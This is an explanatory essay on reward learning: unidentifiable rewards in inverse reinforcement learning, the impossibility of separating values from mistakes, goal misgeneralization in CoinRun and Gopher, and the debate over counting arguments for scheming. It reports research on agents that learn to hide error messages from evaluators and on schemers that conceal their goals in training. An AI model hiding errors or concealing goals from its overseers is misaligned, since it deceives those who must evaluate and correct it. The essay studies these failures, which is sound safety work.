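Under all three sets of tastes, she rows on 73% of mornings, however long we watch her. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the motorboat trip would be the best thing that could happen to her or the worst. Infinitely many other sets of tastes fit equally well, because if north is worth $a$ and south is worth $b$, her behaviour establishes only that $\frac{a+b}{2} = 1$. The motorboat trip can have any value $L$, since setting $a = L$ and $b = 2 - L$ fits the data.

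The theorem generalises this. For any list of values for actions in the new environment, some reward function fits all the training data and gives every action its listed value, provided that each action's probabilities of leading to the various states have changed at all. The proof is the calculation above. Training gives one equation for the rewards that can follow an action, deployment gives another, and two different sets of probabilities always give equations with a joint solution.

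Even a small change in the probabilities matters. Suppose that instead of a motorboat the woman gets slightly better oars, which raise her chance of reaching the north landing from 50% to 51%. If she hates north and loves south as much as in the table, rowing is now worth $0.51 \times (-99) + 0.49 \times 101 = -1$, so she would do better to stay at home. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any change in the transition probabilities, however small, there are two reward functions that fit the same behaviour but are as far apart as the paper's measure allows.

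They illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, but in deployment the slipping stops. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If each function gives the opposite rewards for the matching leftward moves, both favour going right while the agent slips. Once the slipping stops, the second favours going left, because it gives −1 for moving straight right and 1 for moving straight left.

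These are worst cases. If the rewards are limited, a small change in the environment can cause only a limited error. Suppose neither landing can be worth more than 100 or less than −100. The value of rowing with the better oars must then lie between about −1 and 3, while the motorboat trip could be worth anything from −98 to 100. An observer who finds extreme tastes implausible would guess that the woman likes both landings equally, and would often be right. But that guess comes from the observer's inductive bias, since extreme tastes fit the data just as well.

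Skalse and colleagues make the same point about larger changes. Before presenting the theorem, they give the obvious case: if the states that an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. This case best describes an option no human has judged.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 4.2 applies to demonstrations and to any other data that can be calculated from the average values of actions. It doesn't apply to comparisons of trajectories, because someone can ask the woman directly about the two landings. Developers train most chatbots' reward models on comparisons, so the theorem doesn't cover those models. They face the island problem instead, and real comparisons are also finite and cover only a small part of what is possible.

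The theorem also requires a reward that depends on where an action leads. If rowing had to earn the same reward whichever landing the woman reached, an average of 1 would mean a reward of 1 at every landing, and redistribution would be impossible. Many researchers define rewards in this narrower way.

The narrower definition only reduces the ambiguity, because rewards can be attached to the landings instead. If rowing itself has a reward of 0, and the woman receives 101 for the time she spends at the north landing and −99 for the time she spends at the south landing, no reward depends on where an action leads, yet her decision at home still depends only on the average. This remaining ambiguity is called potential shaping. It leaves one free number for each state instead of one for each action in each state, but that is still enough to misjudge the motorboat.

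Potential shaping also causes trouble when a machine discounts later rewards less than the person it learned from. Suppose the person counts a reward that comes one step later at 90% of its size. Add 90 to the reward for entering some state and take 100 off the reward for leaving it one step later. Any plan that passes through the state is worth the same to the person as before, since 90% of 100 is 90. But a machine that counts later rewards at 95% will value those plans 5 lower, and bigger adjustments can make the gap arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that no difference in discounting is small enough to rule out this problem in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

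### Watching people in several environments

Suppose the observer also watches the woman on windy mornings, when the boat reaches the north landing three times out of four. If she likes both landings equally, rowing is still worth 1 and she still rows 73% of the time. If she loves north, rowing is worth 51 and she will almost always row. If she hates north, it is worth −49 and she will almost never row. The observer could therefore tell these three cases apart after a few windy mornings, which was impossible even with years of calm ones.

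Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner free to choose the transition probabilities can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible after a small number of experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two environments are typically enough to determine a reward up to an added constant, if the reward doesn't depend on where an action leads. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this result into a condition that can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. All 100 pairs of environments they generated at random satisfied it.

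Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. If some part of the world changes by itself, whatever the agent does, behaviour can't reveal how much the agent values it. The woman might love windy days or hate them, but she can't affect the wind, so her feelings about it never influence a choice. For the same reason the gap is usually harmless, though it could matter if somebody built a machine that could control the wind. In a simulated grid with wind, the researchers observed four experts who faced different wind patterns. They could not recover the true reward, but the reward they recovered produced the best policy under new wind patterns.

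Their exact condition for safe transfer is that watching an expert in the new environment would teach the learner nothing new about the reward. Otherwise, some reward function fits all the old data but leads to a worse policy in the new environment. The implant fails this test. Seeing what people chose in a town where implants were on sale would reveal a great deal about whether they care about contentment or reports of it, but no such town exists.

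Recent work has reduced the method's requirements without removing this limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, while one learned from a single expert is guaranteed to transfer only when the changes are small. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, might change the friction or weight of an object. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But if the available environments don't expose some part of the reward, their guarantee for a new environment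 includes an error that more data can't remove.

Comparisons have the same problem. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as distance to a goal and contact with lava. They prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can fail to determine the weights, because feedback reveals only the weights of differences that the environment can produce. The town is an example. Let an option's score be $w$ times its contentment points plus $1-w$ times its report points. In ordinary towns the two kinds of points are always equal, so every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 gives the same comparisons and fits the feedback.

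Larian and colleagues then chose environments and questions to expose as many such differences as possible. On simulated grids, the rewards learned this way led to perfect behaviour on new grids, while rewards learned from the same number of random questions did much worse. In a world with lava, random comparisons were less informative than emergency stops, since two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched lava. But the teacher in these experiments already knew the true reward, and the new grids had the same features as the old ones, advantages that someone choosing questions about human values lacks.

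### Choosing when several reward functions still fit

Most reward-learning methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping the whole set and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across it. That error also measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use.

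Their example is a simulated person, Alice, travelling along a three-lane road with objects on it. She values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't even determine which she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. More feedback would narrow the range, but the same calculation works for ambiguity that no amount of data can remove.

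In the town, clean water scores 8 for every value of $w$, while the implant scores anything from 1 to 10. The water therefore falls short of the better option by at most 2 points, while the implant could fall short by 7. Water is the cautious choice and a sensible one, and the machine can make it without knowing which function is right.

The cautious choice depends heavily on which functions are in the set, though. If we add a function that agrees with the others about familiar options but gives the implant 1,000, choosing the water could now mean losing 992 points, so the cautious choice becomes the implant. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by limiting every reward to between 0 and 1. Such a limit is easy to defend for a familiar road, but limiting how good or bad an option outside human experience could be is already a judgment about its value that the data don't supply.

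### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The results so far assume that the person giving feedback sees everything, but evaluators of AI systems often see only a log or a final answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what further ambiguity this creates. In their model the evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares options by their average value under that belief.

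If evaluators see everything, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. If they see only part, the comparisons determine only the average reward of trajectories that look the same to them. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent used the command, so the evaluator's feedback determines only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

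This is the same problem as in the river example. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and their average reward is 1, the rewards might be 1 and 1, or 101 for success with hidden errors and −99 for success without. A system that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide its errors. Comparisons don't help this time, because the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart.

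The ambiguity sometimes disappears, as in another example where the agent chooses between a quiet installation and one that fills the log with detail. The evaluator's beliefs alone would allow one alternative set of trajectory totals, but each total must be the sum of the rewards for the states in that trajectory, and no state rewards produce those alternative totals.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators in four settings. Ordinary training, which assumes that the evaluator saw everything, never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's actual beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

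The improved method requires knowing what evaluators believe. Where no ambiguity remains, small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies the task by modelling beliefs about the features that matter to the evaluator, which might be practical for installation logs. But people may be badly mistaken about what an unfamiliar option such as the implant would do to them, and a machine that must infer both their mistakes and their values has more unknowns to find from the same choices.

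## Armstrong and Mindermann's proof: simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

The reward-identification theorems assume that the learner knows how people turn their values into choices, either without error or with errors that follow a known formula. Real people also make mistakes that fit no simple formula. They eat more than they meant to, underestimate how long work will take, and offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing an irrelevant large number. A learner that doesn't know which choices are mistakes has to infer the mistakes and the values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

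### Four explanations of a daily cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function $R$, whose numbers here lie between −1 and 1, and a *planner* $p$. The planner is the procedure, possibly a very irrational one, that turns rewards into behaviour. It includes the person's reasoning, forgetfulness, weakness of will and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's policy, $p(R) = \pi$.

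Suppose Ben orders cake at the same café every day, although salad is also on the menu.

| What Ben values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake 1, salad 0 | He picks the option with the highest reward |
| Cake 0, salad 1 | He means to pick the highest, but gives in when he smells cake |
| Cake 0, salad 1 | He picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Cake 0, salad 0 | He orders cake whatever the rewards are |

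All four explanations predict cake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Ben's entire policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation. That includes what he would order after a warning from his doctor, and what he would say if a friend asked whether he wished he ate less cake. Watching Ben for longer or asking him therefore can't help this observer find the right explanation.

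It still doesn't settle what Ben values. An observer can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores the rewards and does exactly what Ben does, and the pair will fit his behaviour perfectly. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every possible policy, no matter how many environments the observer sees Ben in. New environments helped with the woman on the river bank only because the observer knew how she made decisions.

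A machine that serves Ben lunch must now choose without knowing whether he prefers cake or salad. Its *regret* is the difference between the best reward it could have got for him and the reward it did get. If cake is worth 1 to him and salad −1, bringing salad causes a regret of 2, the most possible for one meal. If the values are reversed, bringing cake causes the same regret. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no strategy can guarantee better, because for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

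### Why simplicity looked like the answer

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. They often matter little in practice because they assume that every hypothesis is equally likely, while sensible learners start out favouring simple ones. This is in line with Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

One way to make the maxim exact is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to list them. A learner can then halve its initial confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit of program it needs, so that a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth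 of the weight. (Trained neural networks also tend to favour simple functions, but in a different sense of "simple".)

This rule would eliminate quus, because a program for quus is a program for addition with an extra clause about 57. We might hope it would also eliminate the stranger explanations of Ben.

It doesn't, because those explanations are very short. Take the shortest program that produces Ben's behaviour. No pair that fits him can be much shorter than this program, since a few extra lines of code would run the pair's planner on its reward function and so produce the same behaviour. But three trivial pairs are hardly any longer, because we can write each of them by adding a few lines to that program:

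- Ben values nothing, and his planner simply does what Ben does.
- Ben gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the highest immediate reward.
- Ben gets −1 for doing whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the lowest.

All three are therefore close to the minimum possible complexity. A machine that adopted the first would have no reason to do anything for Ben. If it adopted the second, it would conclude that he had wanted to make every mistake he made, including missing deadlines. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, since the first pair runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.

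Suppose we somehow exclude the trivial pairs. There is still an opposite to the correct pair. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what $p$ would do. Flipping the signs twice changes nothing, so

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If Ben really values salad and gives in to cake, the reversed pair describes a man who dislikes salad, tries to get it anyway, and keeps mistakenly ordering the cake he prefers. This description is absurd, but it predicts everything Ben does and takes only a couple more minus signs to write down. It's also more dangerous than the trivial pairs, because its reward function contains all the detail of Ben's values with the signs reversed, so a machine that maximised it would seek whatever Ben wants least.

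### How much of this is a proof

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a billion digits, and Occam's razor would then select the correct pair. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or applying a planner to a reward function take only a short program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so they call the simplicity results semi-formal. The restriction seems fair, since anyone who designed a language around the correct pair would already have to know which pair was correct.

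A more serious gap is that the theorems show the trivial pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but don't show that the correct pair is more complex. Ben's brain may contain something like a reward function and a planner, and the shortest program for his behaviour may work by running the planner on the reward function. The correct pair would then be the simplest, and the trivial pairs would be the same program with a few lines added.

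Armstrong and Mindermann think this unlikely, but they conjecture it rather than prove it. They point out that a correct pair has to specify the size of every bias, and that irrelevant numbers, for example, seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That shows the pair is complicated, but it has to be compared with Ben's behaviour, which is complicated too. Their better argument is that people divide the same behaviour into values and mistakes differently. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts, and even one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. If several divisions of Ben's behaviour are defensible, choosing one takes information that his behaviour doesn't contain.

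The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Its extra minus signs make it only a few bits longer. A strict follower of Occam's razor might reject it for that, but the difference could disappear in a language with a built-in command for finding the lowest number instead of the highest.

The same kind of argument can be made about physics: one could "explain" the history of the universe by saying that it began empty and that the laws of nature are a list of everything that happened next. The follow-up essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that an engineer can use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions, whereas two accounts of Ben's preferences can make identical predictions about Ben and still lead a machine to fetch different lunches.

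### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Examples are "people are usually at least somewhat rational" and "being swayed by an irrelevant number is an error". Nobody can deduce these assumptions from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann connect with David Hume's claim that facts about what *is* never imply what *ought* to be.

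Looking inside the person may help, but it still requires assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confident manner that he will. The two motives imply exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same act. If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we could check whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but we would first have to know which parts of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob. In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong drew a diagram of a simple agent, erased the labels, and showed that "knowledge" and "preferences" could swap places without changing how the agent worked.

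Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. In Armstrong's example, a clickbait filter removes a good article, and the programmer calls this a bug and patches it. Since nothing in the data identifies the removal as a mistake, her patch adds her own judgment of what is worth reading. This works well enough as long as her users share that judgment.

Researchers have since tried to find out how few assumptions are enough to separate values from mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong theory of her mistakes might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the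 planners of simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. To escape the impossibility result, they assumed either that the agents were close to rational, which excludes the reversed pair, or that the learner knew the true rewards for some tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this gain.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, got much better results by dropping the planner. They trained a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards a goal without picking up the object it was meant to place there. The model inferred a reward from these gestures, and a new system trained on that reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on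 average, compared with 90% for a system trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

The method still relies on this assumption, because someone supplied the true rewards for 1,280 training tasks. It also requires people to make the same kinds of mistakes in deployment as in training. When the labelled situations didn't cover every situation the new system might reach, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks that the system could exploit. More labels can't fill this gap for options no human has judged.

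Researchers working on chatbots make similar choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies how rational the training method assumes a rater is in each comparison, so that the rater's choice counts for less when a bias probably influenced it. This is a sensible fix if the developers have identified the bias correctly.

### People already agree about many mistakes

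If what is missing is shared judgments about what counts as a mistake, language models seem to have them already. Human writing is full of people regretting cake, excusing missed deadlines and telling their friends to leave terrible boyfriends. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends a version of this reply, arguing that language models learn values by imitating human arguments, and learn them well enough for most common situations that people have discussed in text. For example, a model asked to supply a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material.

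Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in their judgments of one another. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A model can learn to predict these judgments from text, because what people *call* a mistake is an ordinary fact about behaviour. The developer then needs to add only the normative assumption that the machine should treat those judgments as correct.

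There is some evidence that models have learned them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to infer what people wanted from 47 observed choices. The inferences of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. But the human judges assume other people are more rational than they really are. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which of two gambles people would pick, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the higher average payout, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. Newer models may predict gambles better, but a model that judges people as people do will sometimes interpret a mistake as a preference.

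People can also identify some of their own mistakes. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* describes an experiment in which participants said which principles they wanted their decisions to follow and then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a principle they had endorsed, many changed the choice. People agree less in harder cases. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

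The reply largely succeeds for familiar errors. A current language model given Ben's complaints about his diet will not infer that he is trying to get the least of what he values. The theorem still holds, but it concerns a learner that uses only behaviour and favours shorter programs, and developers do not have to build a learner like that.

It is less clear how far the judgments extend. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases teach a machine roughly what these words mean, and it can then make proper use of psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate. The machine's categories match ours on the labelled examples but go wrong beyond them,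 and making the machine more intelligent doesn't help, because the categories themselves are not well defined. Language models' success with cases like Ben's is good evidence for the optimistic view of familiar cases, but weaker evidence about cases nobody has written about.

A resident of the town might refuse to let a hospital copy her mind, even though the copy would live happily and she would be paid. She may value being the only one of her, or she may misunderstand what a copy is, or she may just be wary of anything new, as people once were of vaccines. A model can predict that some readers would call her refusal a value and others a bias, but there is no agreed judgment for it to predict. De Font-Reaulx's method of inferring some values from others doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it assumes that a person's values fit together rationally, and readers disagree about whether the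 refusal fits her other values.

Options that change people's judgment are harder still. Suppose that an implant makes its wearers pursue new wishes, and that an observer knows exactly how they would behave with and without it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this behaviour fits two accounts equally well. In the first, the wearers are rational and their new wishes are part of what they always valued, while in the second, their values are unchanged and the implant has overridden them. Most of us would choose the second account, but a machine that is only fairly sure of it may still install the implant. Say that clean water scores 8 out of 10 by the town's existing values. The implant scores 7.9 by those values, but it gives everybody new wishes so easy to satisfy that it scores 10 by them. If the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that the new wishes are the ones that count, the implant's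 expected score is 8.11, which is higher than clean water's.

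## The CoinRun agent: why training selected an unintended goal

When several goals fit the same data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers can't work out the biases of real learners from theorems, so they have to train some and observe what they learn. The best-known case is an agent that learned to play a video game called CoinRun. The game itself awarded the points, so careless human judgments can't explain what the agent learned.

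### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

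Once the agent played well, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. However, it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

In every training level, the agent earned the same points whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have failed, but less worryingly, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one.

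The agent had learned to move right rather than to get to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. The training method also uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The same rewards had therefore produced two different unintended goals in one system, moving right in the agent and reaching the wall in the critic.

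Three more experiments followed the same plan:

| What earned the reward | What was also true in training | What the agent did when that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cheese in a maze | The cheese was in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | The target was the only yellow object | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
| Opening chests with keys | Chests outnumbered keys two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them |

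### How many counterexamples it takes

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further.

A few counterexamples are not always enough, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three similar mazes and varied the share of levels in which the intended and unintended goals called for different behaviour. In two of the mazes, agents kept learning the unintended goal until these levels made up about 10% of training, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent it.

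In principle, a single telling level rules out the wrong goal. But training selects only for good average performance, and it never reaches the best possible agent. If 1% of levels are telling and an agent can earn at most 1 point per level, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training may well stop before removing so small a loss, so a wrong goal can survive when telling levels are rare.

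Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second program finds the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a gap called regret, and trains the agent on them. An agent that runs to the corner regardless of the cheese then gets more and more levels with the cheese somewhere else. The most advanced version performed well in all three mazes, even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. That version was given the best achievable score for every level, and versions that had to estimate it did worse.

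The remedy also requires a correct reward in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, as the researchers acknowledge. A maze program can award the right points wherever it puts the cheese, but nobody can assign a reward known to be correct for the implant, because no human has judged it.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave ten example dialogues to Gopher, a DeepMind language model. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the two unknown values one at a time before answering. Gopher then had to evaluate new expressions in the same way.

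Gopher coped well with one unknown or three. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user answered. The instructions had said to give the value once all the variables were known. All ten examples contained two unknowns, so they fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask at least one question before you answer", and Gopher followed the second rule. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but those examples still don't show what to do when there are no unknowns.

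### Was the reward wrong, or the learning?

A designer can also get an unintended result by rewarding the wrong thing, which researchers call *misspecification*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this did not happen in CoinRun, because the agent got a reward if and only if it collected the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by how much reward the agent gets. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly for doing something unintended, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved.

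Armstrong regards misspecification and misgeneralization as variations of one problem, because in both the designer has failed to communicate to the machine what she wanted. On this view, the specification includes the training levels as well as the scoring rule, and a designer who trains an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place hasn't made clear that the goal is the coin rather than the place.

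The distinction is clear for a game, because the program can work out the correct score for any level, even one the agent never saw. It is much less clear when the reward comes from people. InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI released in 2022, would give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, since the intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have given such answers high marks. Whether it was misgeneralization depends on how the raters would have marked a polite refusal, and InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

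For the implant, the distinction makes sense only if people's existing dispositions or instructions already imply a verdict.

### The counting argument

A more capable learner might also learn an unintended goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes two advanced systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend, while the other has a different goal but is smart enough to know that it will be penalised for showing it. Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from advanced AI, calls the second kind a *schemer*. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, he considers the argument that, if we know nothing else, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training and only a few are the intended ones.

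This is a *counting argument*. People often argue more broadly that the learned function will probably be unintended, because most functions that fit the training data are unintended. Yudkowsky's observation that there are an enormous number of ways to sort images into smiles and non-smiles might suggest the same conclusion.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the argument would also prove that neural networks never learn anything. They consider a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions give nonsense answers to the other problems, yet networks trained this way do get unseen problems right. Larger networks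 can represent even more of these bad functions, but they usually do better than small ones.

Networks can represent the bad functions. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail elsewhere. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their internal settings were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of the new cases right. Normal training could therefore have ended at a bad function, but it consistently didn't.

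Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake lies in the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possibility deserves equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if we pick its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint. The question has no single answer until we specify how to pick the line. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are dangerous depends on how we describe the possibilities.

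### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith answered that he had never relied on an exact count. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to be confident that he did not eat Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that on another day he played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting cinemas gave the wrong answer about Bob's leisure, but we learn little from this about where he eats. Likewise, when networks generalise well on ordinary tests, this shows that their bias is useful there, but not that it disfavours schemers. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about the bias would matter much more than any count.

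Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, rather than functions. Many different settings can produce the same function. As a simple analogy, suppose that every computer program is exactly 100 bits long. A rule that takes 20 bits to write down leaves 80 bits that can be anything, so $2^{80}$ programs carry it out. A rule that takes 90 bits leaves only 10 free, so just $2^{10}$ programs, or about a thousand, carry it out. If we choose a program at random from those that fit the data, we will probably get a simple rule, even though complicated rules far outnumber simple ones.

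With this way of counting, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail on new sums. It also becomes an argument about simplicity, so whether it still predicts unintended goals depends on whether the intended goal is simple. Hubinger admits that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to do the count.

In a similar exchange about the 2026 essay, one critic argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description that didn't have friendliness built in. The essay's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly because it selected for them. The author still thinks a count of possibilities is *some* evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles how developers train AI systems.

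The new sums in the addition example were the same length as the ones the network had trained on, and Barman and colleagues' models did far worse on longer sums. A model can therefore succeed on new cases of a familiar kind and still fail on unfamiliar kinds.

Belrose and Pope come close to granting this when they discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but in a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, snapping at black dots feeds it just as well. Fodor thought evolution needed a way to select one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't, because it only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is a good answer for frogs, but it gives no assurance that a learner will behave well when it faces options that neither it nor its trainers have met.

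### Simple for the network

Even a single artificial neuron with random parameters computes some functions more often than others. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. There are 16 functions that assign a yes or no to the four combinations of inputs, and only two of them give the same output for all four. If we draw the two weights and the third number at random between −1 and 1, the neuron computes one of those two functions 54% of the time. No draw makes it output "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise.

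Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2019 that deep networks generalise well because far more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Belrose and Pope point to a related bias towards functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does. They take this as evidence against scheming, since a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is unobserved.

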